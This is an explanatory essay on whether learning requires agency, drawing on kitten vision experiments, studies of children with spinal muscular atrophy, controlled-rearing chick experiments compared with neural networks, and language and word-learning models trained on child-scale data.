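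In terms of initiating, controlling and monitoring movement, the kittens differed roughly as follows:

| Kitten | Initiated its own travel | Controlled its travel | Watched closely | Told depth on the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in a harness | Yes | Yes, within a circle | Probably | Yes |
| Carried past stripes | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Sitting in front of toy cars | Did not travel | Did not travel | Yes | Yes |
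| Driving a cart with its head | Yes | Could start and stop it | Yes | Yes |

The kittens that watched toy cars neither started nor controlled any travel, yet they still learned to see depth, so walking isn't necessary for that ability. Attention is consistent with the results in all four rows of the table. But the comparison changed what the kittens saw as well as how much it interested them, and cars moving at different distances may provide more information about depth than a striped wall does.

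Attention may itself be a kind of agency, rather than an alternative explanation. The kittens moved their heads freely and often while they watched the cars, and Walk and colleagues wrote that these movements helped the kittens discover "a world in depth". A kitten that turns its head to follow a car initiates and controls a movement and sees the result. Attention and movement are also closely connected from early infancy. *The Integration of Body Movement and Attention in Young Infants* reports that the general body movement of one- and three-month-old babies changes rapidly before they spontaneously look at something new.

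The difference between the two explanations depends on how widely one defines agency. If agency means deciding where to go, the toy car results show that kittens can learn about depth without it. If it includes looking around, every kitten in these experiments had it, so we can't tell from the results whether it is necessary. If any attention at all counts as agency, "learning requires agency" means little more than that an animal has to be awake and attentive to learn. Few people who deny that machines are intelligent have that definition in mind, because they want a system to act for itself.

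Hein later tested the role of eye movements more directly. *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (Hein, 1980) describes kittens that grew up in the dark until he cut the nerves that move one eye and closed the other. They then lived in the light and walked freely. In five kittens, the open eye stayed motionless for 12 weeks, during which they kept bumping into obstacles. The nerves then began to grow back, and a week after the first eye movements, the kittens crossed an obstacle course quickly without a collision. In four others, Hein made the paralysis permanent, and they still could not guide their movements by sight a year later.

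Walking freely was therefore not enough. The operation also blurred the kittens' close vision, but Hein ruled this out as the cause. Four kittens whose eyes could move learned within a week, even though Hein had used eye drops to give them the same blur.

Eye movements might matter because the kitten chooses where to look, or because they provide its brain with information about where the eye is pointing. The brain needs this information because an image on the left of the retina can come from an object straight ahead or far to one side, depending on the eye's position. In a preliminary study, Hein removed one eye from each of two kittens and cut the nerve that carries signals about the other eye's position. The remaining eye moved normally, so the kittens could still choose where to look, but after two weeks in the light they could not use it to guide their behaviour. The study included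 only two kittens, but the result agrees with Rock's view that movement matters because of the information it makes available.

### Children who have never crawled

Blinking and avoiding a drop are much simpler than solving a wide range of new problems. Studies of human infants have examined whether moving around also matters for memory and reasoning about space. In one common task, an adult hides a toy several times in one place, then hides it in another while the infant watches. Young infants keep searching in the old place, but usually stop making this error at around 12 months. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews a study in which infants of eight and a half months who could crawl, or had moved about in a baby-walker, did better than others of the same age. In another study, infants with less than four weeks' experience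 of moving did no better than those who couldn't move around.

Infants who crawl early may differ in other ways, such as being more curious. Studying children who start late for medical reasons helps to separate the effects of crawling from those of age. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes seven infants with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly. They began to crawl at 19.6 months on average, and afterwards improved markedly on three tasks, including following where an adult pointed and recognising an object's shape when its size and colour changed. The timing suggests that moving about helps, though the effect may not last. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière found that how much children explored predicted their spatial memory at four and six, but the age at which they started to move by themselves did not.

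To find out whether locomotion is necessary, researchers need to study children who never had it. Many children with cerebral palsy have trouble both moving and thinking about space, but *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* explains that their movement disorder comes from an early brain injury, which may affect thinking directly. Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles but leaves the senses normal. Children with type 1 never sit without support. Those with type 2 can sit but not crawl or walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk.

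Rivière and colleagues studied children with type 2 who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. They compared them with healthy children of the same age in three experiments:

| Task | Children with the disease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a toy under one of several cups after the tray has turned half a circle | 12, aged 21 to 36 months | No difference |
| Find a toy after an adult has moved it out of sight among three places | 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Better than healthy children |
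| Understand and use spatial words in French | 12, aged 24 to 37 months | Equal in understanding, better in use |

In the language task they did especially well with "in front of" and "behind", which children normally find difficult. The advantages may not be reliable with groups this small, but the results show no sign of the large deficit one would expect if thinking about space depended on moving through it.

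Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations. One is attention, as with the kittens. In the task with three hiding places, the children with the disease took longer to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, so muscle weakness alone can't explain the delay, and they may have been studying the scene. The other explanation is social. A child who can't fetch a toy has to get an adult to fetch it, so "behind the chair" is a more useful phrase for her than for a child who can crawl there. She can't move around by herself, but she acts on the world by asking adults for things and correcting them when they bring the wrong one.

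*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) summarises a larger study of general intelligence, published in 2002 by Alexander von Gontard and colleagues. They gave standard intelligence tests to 96 patients aged 6 to 18 (18 with type 1, 58 with type 2 and 20 with type 3), 45 unaffected brothers and sisters, and 59 other healthy children. The patients' intelligence was normal, the adolescent patients scored higher than healthy adolescents, and scores did not differ between the three types. If general intelligence needed early locomotion, the children with type 3, who had learned to walk, should have scored higher than those with type 2.

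The evidence is weaker for the most severely affected children. Von Gontard's group began with 261 patients, but 128 had died, mostly those with type 1, and some of the surviving type 1 patients were borderline cases of type 2. Polido and colleagues also reviewed eight other studies. Of the nine, three found normal performance, three found performance above average in some respects, and three found it below average. The below-average results came more often from studies with many type 1 children.

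One of those studies used an eye-tracking camera to test 12 children with type 1, aged three to nine, who answered by looking at a screen for two seconds. They matched identical pictures as accurately as healthy children but did worse at matching capital letters with small ones or numerals with number words. Children who can hardly move or speak can act on very little, so this result would be expected if agency in a broad sense helps intelligence develop. But they may also have had less teaching, and some were unfamiliar with the equipment. Another of the low results came from interviews with parents and had no healthy comparison group. Extreme restriction may slow some kinds of learning, but these studies don't show that lack of agency is the reason.

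### Help, cause or part

The role of self-movement depends on the ability. The kitten experiments support the view that an animal must move itself and see consistent results from its movements before it can guide a paw or a step by sight. The evidence is strongest for reaching, since kittens could not guide their paws using an eye that had never seen those paws. The toy-car results suggest that walking helps kittens tell a deep drop from a shallow one but isn't necessary. Self-movement also helps adults adapt to prisms and probably helps infants search and remember, but the failed replications and the findings from children with spinal muscular atrophy are evidence against its being necessary.

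Enactivists claim that activity plays a constitutive role, but Hein's results count against the version of this claim that concerns eye movements. When he paralysed an eye in kittens that had grown up in the light, they could still use it to walk and reach accurately, although they had needed eye movements to learn to do this.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested the claim in people, using a device that matched the partners' experiences more closely than the carousel did. It vibrates in the user's hand with a strength that depends on the distance to nearby objects. They fixed two of these devices to one sliding bar and blindfolded 35 pairs of volunteers. One person in each pair moved the bar for five seconds while the other rested a hand on it and felt the same movements and vibrations. Both then judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment found no evidence that controlling the bar changed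 how well people perceived width. This result is not decisive, because several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, and people who already know how to perceive may not need control even if learners do.

Bermejo and colleagues can reply that the passive partner was still active, because she paid attention and kept herself from resisting the movement. They count such hidden activity as self-generated, citing paralysed patients who learn to operate a computer with brain signals. An experiment that only restrains the body cannot refute a claim about such activity. Adults who lose initiative after brain damage are a better test, because their urge to act is itself reduced.

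The normal scores of children who never walked show that locomotion is not an enabling factor for general intelligence. They don't rule out agency as one, because these children still chose what to look at, asked for what they wanted and noticed whether they got it. No one could ethically take those abilities away from a child, but researchers can build simulated agents that cannot move freely and networks that do not control their visual input.

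## Newborn chicks and networks given the same visual input

An image-recognition network may train on millions of photographs of thousands of kinds of object. A toddler sees far fewer objects, but she walks around them and picks them up, so she sees each one from hundreds of angles. If she recognises a cup from a new angle and the network doesn't, she may be better at learning or may just have had better views to learn from. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all comparisons of animals with machines have this flaw, because the two learned from different visual input. To remove it, researchers have to raise the animal and the machine in the same surroundings and give them the same test.

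Most newborn animals need a parent, but a domestic chick can walk and feed itself on the day it hatches. Researchers can therefore hatch it in the dark, carry it to a chamber using night-vision goggles, and control everything it sees from then on, which nobody can do with a child. They call this method controlled rearing.

### What a chick learns from one object

Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see in their first few days and try to rejoin it when separated. In nature, this object is usually the mother hen. Experimenters can use this attachment to test what a chick recognises without training or rewarding it.

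Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, raised 35 chicks, each alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. Even the food was grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. The experiment went as follows:

1. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one, about 8 cm long, on one of the screens. It rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, and the chick never saw it from any other angle.
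2. In the second week, the chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed its own object, from the old angle or from one of 11 new ones. The other showed an unfamiliar object of similar size and colour.
3. A camera in the ceiling tracked the chick. A test counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object than near the other one.

Wood made the test hard by showing the unfamiliar object from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object then usually matched the chick's memories more closely, so a chick that merely compared images would usually have gone to the wrong screen. As a group, the chicks recognised their object from all 12 angles. In Pak and colleagues' analysis, 87% of individual chicks succeeded. *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* reports that a chick that has seen only one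 face can also tell it from most others.

One object seen from one side seems too little to learn this from, and Wood concluded that powerful machinery for recognising objects is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain". But that machinery needs certain kinds of visual experience to work. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised 12 chicks with moving line drawings of the same objects, without colour, texture or shading. After more than 100 hours with a drawing, the chicks as a group still performed at chance when tested with drawings, although four did slightly better. All 11 chicks in a comparison group that saw the full object succeeded. In earlier experiments, chicks also failed if their object moved too fast or too jerkily. All these chicks could move and look around freely, so freedom to act was not enough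 for learning.

### A virtual copy of the chamber

To compare chicks with networks, Wood's group at Indiana University builds what it calls a digital twin of the experiment:

1. Programmers copy the chamber in a video game engine, with the same proportions, screens and object.
2. A simulated agent with a camera on its head picks a random spot and moves there while facing the object. It then turns its head in each direction and picks another spot. The camera records ten images a second.
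3. A network starts from random weights and trains on these images without any labels. It learns to group images that are close together in time.
4. The researchers freeze the network and show it simulated views from the chicks' test. They then measure how well it separates the two objects when it sees them from new angles.

In the third step, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, or code. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, give the quantity that training reduces:

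$$\text{loss}_t = -\ln \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the code for the image at time $t$, $s$ measures how similar two codes are, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The top of the fraction covers the next two images, and the bottom covers every image in the batch except the one at time $t$. If there are ten such images and the network gives every image the same code, the loss is $-\ln(2/10)$, or 1.61. If the similarity is instead 1 for the next two images and 0 for the other eight, the loss falls to 0.43. Successive images usually show the same thing from slightly different angles, so the network learns to ignore the angle.

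Pandey and colleagues used transformers, which, unlike convolutional networks, have no built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. After training on 80,000 images, the transformers separated the two objects about as well as the chicks did. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to many convolutional networks. Trained with five different learning methods, these networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small four-layer network that learned only from timing improved from 52.5% before training to 77.2% after it. Most of the networks that learned from timing also did better or worse at the same angles as the chicks did.

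The scores should be interpreted carefully because the researchers read the networks' codes with a simple classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, and no chick ever got labels. With this help, even an untrained 34-layer convolutional network scored 76.1%. Only the improvement over an untrained network is evidence of learning, and it ranged from 28.8 points for a 10-layer network to 4.2 for the 34-layer one. In a stricter test without labels, the researchers trained networks to reconstruct images of a single object, then checked whether they reconstructed it better than an unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of the four sizes of transformer did.

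Wood, a co-author of the 2024 paper, used it to revise his 2013 conclusion. Pandey and colleagues now argue that a newborn brain needs only general machinery for learning from changes over time, because a chick's surroundings provide enough information for it to learn the rest.

### Learners that had to move themselves

The networks in those comparisons learned from recordings. Pak and colleagues instead put 312 learners in control of simulated bodies in the virtual chamber. The learners received no reward from outside. A curiosity program gave them a higher score for views that were new or hard to predict, and they adjusted their movements to score higher over a million time steps. The researchers then gave them the chicks' tests:

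| Measure | Chicks | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the object, with a blank screen as the alternative | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised their object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the learners preferred the unfamiliar object, as one would expect if they were matching images.

Learners that controlled their own movement therefore did much worse than networks given someone else's recordings. But they also had a harder task, since they had to find their way to the object as well as recognise it. Pak and colleagues doubt that vision was the problem, because similar convolutional networks had learned to recognise objects in the same virtual chambers. They suspect the problem was in the parts of the system that handle memory, decisions and action. The reward may also have been wrong, because a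 curiosity program rewards a learner for finding something new, while an imprinted chick seeks out what it knows.

### From colour to shape

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) used the digital twin to find out which experiences matter. This time the only object in the chamber had two faces, each with its own shape and colour, and made a full turn every six seconds. Real chicks raised with such an object learn to recognise shapes.

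The researchers tested the networks on 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. A network's colour score is the average similarity of its codes for objects of the same colour, and its shape score is the average for objects of the same shape. Before training, the transformers grouped a red square with a red triangle, but after training on 80,000 images, all but the smallest grouped the red square with a blue square.

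Pandey and colleagues then restricted how the agent could move and look, again recording 80,000 images each time. The results for a transformer with six layers were:

| Training images | Shape score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Agent moves around and turns its head | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Agent moves around but always stares at the object | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Agent turns its head but jumps from place to place, with no views in between | 0.27 | 0.23 |
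| Agent jumps only between places nearer to the screen and farther away | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Agent jumps only between places to the left and right | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Same images as in the second row, but in random order | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The restricted networks mostly stopped grouping by colour but didn't start grouping by shape. They had just as many images, so quantity can't explain this failure. Putting the images in random order also prevented shape learning, so the network needed input that showed how one view turned into the next.

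Each score is an average of only three training runs, and restriction didn't always prevent learning. A three-layer transformer learned shape even when the agent jumped only left and right. When the researchers trained ten more copies, four learned shape under that restriction, compared with nine out of ten when the agent moved and looked freely. Convolutional networks scored at least 0.94 for shape under every condition except random order. A network with suitable built-in assumptions can therefore learn shape from much less varied views.

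### Agency or only varied views?

Shape learning failed when the agent couldn't move or look around properly, but this doesn't show that learners must act for themselves. The agent was a camera that followed a script and went to random places, with no aims. The network that later learned from its images had no influence on where the camera went, much like Held and Hein's carried kittens, and didn't even receive a record of its movements. The network still learned to group objects by shape, so a learner can acquire this ability without any agency, from varied views in the right order.

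This doesn't contradict the kitten experiment, because the kittens had to guide their movements by sight, while the network only had to sort images.

Agency may still matter to a real chick, because nobody carries it around its chamber to show it the object from all sides. A chick that never moved would miss most of the views that the network learned from. Its movement would then be an enabling factor, but only as a source of views. The programmers also decided what was worth looking at. Their script kept the camera on the object during every walk and made the agent look around at each stop. A camera that pointed in random directions would have recorded a lot of white wall. A real chick has to learn what to look at or be born with a tendency to look at it.

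### The nativist reply

Nativists hold that animals are born with some knowledge of particular subjects, such as objects, space or number. They can reply that the researchers also built a good deal into the networks from the start.

The clearest example is image augmentation, the common technique of randomly altering training images. In the shape experiments, a program cropped and blurred images, turned some grey and changed the colours of most. The network had to treat the altered versions as alike, which in effect trained it to treat colour as unimportant. Pandey and colleagues tested how much this contributed, using video from head-mounted cameras worn by adults. Without any alterations, the six-layer transformer still grouped objects by colour, with a shape score of 0.05 and a colour score of 0.92. With colour changes alone, its shape score was 0.81. So the preference for shape depended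 heavily on a choice the researchers made. The objection doesn't apply to the earlier networks that learned only from timing, since they had no augmentation, but those networks only had to tell apart two objects of similar colour.

Pandey and colleagues answer that eyes may have the same effect as the alterations. The human eye sees colour best at the centre of its view, so they replaced the alterations with an artificial retina that kept colour in a small central area and turned the rest grey. The larger transformers again came to favour shape, though less strongly. This makes the learning more realistic, but an animal also inherits its retina, so the change moves part of the inheritance from the brain to the eye.

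The learning objective is also inherited. Grouping images by time works because the world usually changes slowly, so whatever is in view now will probably be in view a moment later. That assumption is much more general than built-in knowledge of shapes, but it is still an inductive bias.

Training length is harder to compare. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a brain takes in about ten images a second, so 80,000 images correspond to about four hours of a chick's life, counting time asleep. But the networks were trained on each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. By the same estimate, a chick sees about 3 million images in its first week.

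Some chick behaviour also seems to resist experience. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* summarises a study in which Wood, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others raised chicks in a virtual world where objects stopped existing when hidden. The chicks saw thousands of such cases and no counterexamples, but they still acted as if hidden objects persist. A network that simply fitted its experience would presumably learn that hidden objects stop existing, though someone would have to train one in the same world to be sure.

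Chicks also have an unlearned drive to approach an object and stay near it. They have other unlearned preferences, including one for upward motion. *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* examines the basis of this preference in the brain. The networks that learned from recordings did not need a drive to stay near the object because the script kept it in view. Pak's learners had no script, and most of them never imprinted.

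The digital twins undermine Wood's original argument, because they show that a system can learn from one object what he thought had to be present at birth. They don't show that chicks learn this way, and Pandey and colleagues say that their ingredients are sufficient but may not be necessary. The chick most plausibly inherits a suitable eye, a general way of learning and a tendency to seek out certain things. A genome could specify all of these far more briefly than a catalogue of shapes.

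Even a trait that is present at hatching may come from a kind of learning. Before birth, spontaneous waves of activity pass across an animal's retina. Pandey and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these waves might train a general network into something like a convolutional one, and *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) takes up the idea. If Pandey and colleagues are right, an animal's visual system partly builds itself from signals it generates, without pursuing any goal and so without agency.

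### An experiment that could decide

In their 2023 and 2024 papers, Pandey and colleagues name passive training as a limitation. They suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head, so that a network would receive the views the chick chose. If the network learned more from these than from an equal number of views along a random path, the chick's choices would matter for learning.

But this wouldn't test whether a learner has to make the choices itself. The networks described here have a learning rule that uses only images, so it can't matter who steers. Two copies that start with the same weights and receive the same images in the same order will end up the same, even if only one of them chose the path. Agency could help such a network only by getting it better images.

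A more informative experiment would use a learner that also takes account of movement, for example by predicting the next view from the present view and the command it has just sent to its body. Researchers could then compare three versions:

| Version | Views | Receives the movement commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Chosen by itself | Yes |
| Passenger | The same as the driver's | No |
| Random walker | Equally varied, from random movement | Yes |

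If all three did equally well on the chicks' test, varied views would be enough. If only the passenger did worse, the learner would need information about movement, as Rock argued about people wearing prisms. If only the random walker did worse, the driver's choice of what to look at would matter. The driver would also need something closer to a chick's attachment than the curiosity that Pak and colleagues used. Otherwise, it might do badly just because it wandered away from the object.

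## Word learning from recordings of what children see and hear

Researchers can't control what a child sees the way they did with chicks, but they can count the words children hear and film what the children see at the time. They can then train networks on these recordings to find out how much of a child's early language can be learned from them.

### The data gap

Children hear about 100,000 to 1 million words a month, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). At that rate, a child hears about 3.6 million to 36 million words by age three. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Companies seldom publish how much text they use to train their newest models.

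| Listener | Words heard | Llama 3's training tokens for each word heard |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old who hears 100,000 words a month | 3.6 million | 4.2 million |
| Three-year-old who hears 1 million words a month | 36 million | 420,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old | 100 million | 150,000 |

Many tokens are only parts of words, so counting words on both sides would lower the ratios by about a quarter. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures imply about five. At a million words a month, a child would need 1.25 million years to hear 15 trillion words.

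Griffiths and colleagues take the gap in word counts between children and language models as evidence that the models lack human inductive biases. But word counts leave out everything else a child takes in. A child often hears "cup" while holding one, whereas a language model gets only the word.

### Language models on a child's word budget

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or to 10 million in a smaller division. Entrants may put together their own collection of text or use the standard one, which combines speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories, adult conversation and simple encyclopedia articles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

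The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best English entry on the leaderboard in May 2026 scored 80.75% after training on about 100 million words, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

Other abilities are much weaker. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares a new model with a standard one, both limited to 100 million words:

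| Test | Guessing | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Knowledge of the everyday world | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Knowing that members of a category share its properties | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of which objects are in which box | 20.0% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

A learner without any agency can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from a hundred million words of text, but not much about boxes. Models trained on trillions of words answer questions about boxes far better, so text can supply this knowledge if there is enough of it. Toddlers need hardly any words to learn about boxes, because they learn by putting things in them.

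Cutting the training text from 100 million words to 10 million lowers scores less than one might expect. In 2025, one design averaged 63.0 on the contest's language tasks when trained on 100 million words and 57.3 when trained on 10 million. The winning entry in the 10-million-word division scored 58.3, and no new entry in the 100-million-word division beat 63.0.

The 2025 contest also tested whether a model learns better when something responds to what it produces. In the organisers' demonstration, a small model was given the beginning of a passage and wrote a continuation. A larger model corrected the continuation, and the small one trained on the corrections. The small model averaged 54.1 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a model with the same design that trained only on text. It scored higher on measures of resemblance to people (20.4 against 17.1), which include whether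 the words it predicts badly are the ones that slow human readers down. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction does not yet work as well as ordinary training on text. But the small model wrote only because a program made it write, and it had no goal of its own in communicating, unlike a child who asks for milk, gets water and so has a reason to try again.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) argues that these models resemble children less than the word limits suggest. Only about 10% of the training text for the winner of the second challenge was speech to children, and the 2025 winner with 10 million words used none. Entrants may also go through their text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. More realistic text had mixed effects on scores, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that the models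 learn differently from children.

Arranging the text from simple to complex, roughly as children encounter it, did not consistently help either. Ordering the text by how each piece affects the model's predictions had more influence. A learner may therefore benefit when its current state determines what it gets next, even if it has no aims of its own.

### How a network learns the word "ball"

None of these models connects the word "ball" with the sight of one. Psychologists have proposed that children make such connections through cross-situational learning, which means noticing what is usually present when they hear a word. If a child hears "ball" in a room with a ball, a rug and a dog, and later in a garden with a ball and a tree, the ball is the only thing present both times.

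A contrastive image-text model is a network that learns in this way from pairs of video frames and utterances:

1. An image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers.
2. Every word has its own list of numbers, and the model averages the lists of the words in an utterance.
3. Training adjusts the numbers so that a frame's list is similar to the list for the utterance that went with it, and less similar to the lists for other utterances.

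Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, use a loss like the one for the chick networks, but with utterances in place of later images. For frame $i$ it is

$$\text{loss}_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s(v_i,\,u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(v_i,\,u_j)/\tau}}$$

where $v_i$ is the list for the frame, $u_i$ is the list for its own utterance, $s$ is again their similarity and $\tau$ a constant. The sum covers all the utterances in the batch. A matching formula starts from the utterance and compares it with all the frames.

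Suppose a batch contains three pairs. One pairs a frame of a red ball on a rug with the utterance "get the ball". The other two utterances are "drink your milk" and "where's kitty". At first the frame is equally similar to all three utterances, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Training raises the frame's similarity to "get the ball". If it reaches 0.2 while the other two similarities stay at 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the fraction becomes $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.24.

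This one pair doesn't show whether "ball" refers to the ball or the rug, or whether the word for the ball is "ball" or "get". But "get" and "the" also occur with spoons, shoes and cats, so later pairs move their numbers in many directions. "Ball" keeps occurring with balls, so its numbers settle near those of frames that contain one. To test the model, researchers give it the word and four pictures, and it picks the picture whose numbers are most similar to the word's. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

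### One child, then three

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues applied this method to one child in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a camera on the child's head and transcripts of what people said to him. They trained the image encoder only on this child's video. The model did well on 22 kinds of things from the child's surroundings and modestly on 64 kinds of objects in unfamiliar photographs.

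One child's home might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake used about 500 hours of video from all three children in the same collection and trained separate models on each child's data. Software transcribed 266,000 utterances. Models of three different designs learned to match words with objects from every child's recordings. Their performance depended more on the child's recordings than on the design, partly because the children differed in how often people talked about what was in view.

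These models still learned in an unchildlike way, since they went through shuffled recordings up to 400 times. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, instead ran the first child's recordings once, in the order in which he had lived them. Their system, BabyCL, divides the stream into events of about three minutes and keeps some earlier material to train on again. They tested it on the 22 familiar kinds of things:

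| Training | Correct choices out of four pictures |
|---|---|
| 400 passes in shuffled order | 57.3% |
| BabyCL: one pass in order, with events and stored material | 43.4% |
| One pass in order, with stored material only | 36.4% |
| One pass in order, with nothing stored | 27.5% |

Without stored material, the network did hardly better than guessing. BabyCL regained about half of the lost performance, but its store of video could hold up to 60% of the stream. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the limit to 12%, its best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%. Children presumably relive some of their experience in memory, but nobody knows whether the amount or detail is comparable.

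### Forty-eight children

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used much more video in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, with 2,441 hours from 48 children in mainly English-speaking homes. They paired each utterance with the nearest frame, which gave about 1.7 million pairs. They also separated visual learning from word learning, which earlier studies had combined. They trained an image encoder first, then trained the model to match words with the encoder's output.

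The best model used an encoder trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. In a test of 60 common objects, it chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time, while guessing would again have scored 25%. Models with encoders trained on the children's own video beat chance once they had enough pairs, but they scored far lower than models with the internet-trained encoder at every amount of data.

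The internet encoder might have had an advantage because the test photographs resembled pictures on the internet. Frank and colleagues therefore made a second test from children's videos that they had not used to teach the models words, and the internet encoder still did best. The other encoders could sort the original test photographs by category almost perfectly, but they were much less useful for learning words from messy scenes at home.

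A model trained on video from one or a few children did about as well as one trained on the same amount of video from many. Whether people were talking about something in view mattered a great deal. An AI model judged that the utterance referred to something visible in 10% of the pairs of utterance and video frame. These included some utterances, such as "look at that!", that pointed to an object without naming it. A comparison with human raters suggests that the true share is closer to 16%.

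Training only on this tenth of the data raised the best score to 88.8%. Leaving that tenth out lowered the score sharply, while leaving out an equal number of similar but unrelated pairs raised it slightly. Most of what people say at home is therefore useless to this kind of learner, or even a slight hindrance.

The models also progressed differently from children. At 697 utterances an hour and 4,000 waking hours a year, the full set of pairs corresponds to about seven months of a child's life. One-year-olds have heard more than that, yet they recognise few of the test words. Over the next year they catch up, improving much more steeply than any of the models.

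Frank and colleagues estimated the children's picture-test scores from parents' reports instead of testing the children, assuming that a child gets a word right if she knows it and guesses otherwise. A child who knows 40% of the words would score $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25$, or 55%. Parents may miss words that a baby understands but can't say, which would make the early part of the children's curve look too flat.

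The steep rise also appears in a separate study of the words that children produce. Frank used repeated reports by the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child produces a given word grow with her age $t$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,t^{\kappa}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the child produces the word, and $c$ depends on the child and the word. If every hour of listening were worth the same, $\kappa$ would be 1. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3. Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. With $\kappa = 1$, her chance at 24 months would be 55%, but with $\kappa = 11$ it would be 88%. For language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, $\kappa$ was about 1.

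Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed mature, and that children use words they already know to work out new ones. His evidence is a statistical fit, so it can't separate these causes. Parents reported which words their children said, so part of the rise may also come from children getting better at pronouncing words they had already learned.

### What the children bring

The best network scored 81.6%, but it had help that no child gets, and that help solved much of the problem in advance. Its encoder had been trained on 1.7 billion pictures, and software had already divided the speech into separate written words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

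The poor results with the children's own video show that those networks lacked something, but not that it must be innate. A child's visual system may inherit useful structure, since a genome can carry an inductive bias without specifying any objects. It may also learn most of what it needs before the child's first words. The encoder trained on one frame per second from 2,701 hours of video, less than a year of waking life. A child sees continuous motion, and the chick studies suggest that how one view changes into the next can matter for learning shapes.

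Children may also bring social skills to word learning. Frank and colleagues point out that toddlers pay close attention to what a speaker is referring to, and that those more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. A toddler who follows her father's gaze can pick out the useful tenth of his remarks herself, whereas the network needed an AI model to do this for it. This ability may be partly inherited and partly learned from earlier conversations. The recordings don't show how much each source contributes, because all of them were already influencing every child when recording began.

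### Who chose the pictures

The network learned to match dozens of words with photographs even though it had no agency. It didn't choose a frame, ask for a word or find out whether anyone had understood it. A learner therefore doesn't need agency for this ability, at least when it starts with a good image encoder.

But agency helped produce the recordings. The camera pointed where the child turned her head. If she crawled to a ball and picked it up, the ball filled the frame, and her mother may have said "ball" because she saw her holding it. The network then received a large, clear picture of a ball just as someone named it. The network had no control over the camera, but it got views that another learner had chosen for her own reasons. Adults also selected much of what the recordings captured, by talking about what had caught the child's attention or holding something up for her to see.

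It is hard to say how much this helped. At least five out of six utterances had nothing to do with what was in view, so these choices did not produce a set of clear examples. When Frank and colleagues removed the child's own speech from the training data, the model lost no more accuracy than when they removed the same number of utterances at random. The child's speech could still have helped indirectly, because babbling may prompt an adult to say something useful, and the adult's reply stayed in the data.

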